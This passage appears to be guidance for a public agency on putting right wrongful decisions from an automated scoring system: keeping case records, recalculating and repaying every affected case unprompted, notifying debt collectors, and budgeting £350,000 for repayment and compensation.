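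To be able to repair the harm from a fault, the agency should keep the data, the score, the model version and the final decision for every case, so that it can later list everyone affected. It should then recalculate all their cases, whether or not they complained, and repay what it owes them without requiring an application. It also has to tell any debt collector or other agency that received the wrong result.

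The agency should budget from the start for repaying and compensating people who wrongly lose money. If the pilot suggests that up to 500 people a year will wrongly lose an average of £600, and each is to receive £100 in compensation, the agency should reserve £350,000. Some people will have lost much more, such as a home, and will need an individual assessment. The agency can still pay everyone the basic sum first, so that nobody has to wait for it while officials work out the rest.
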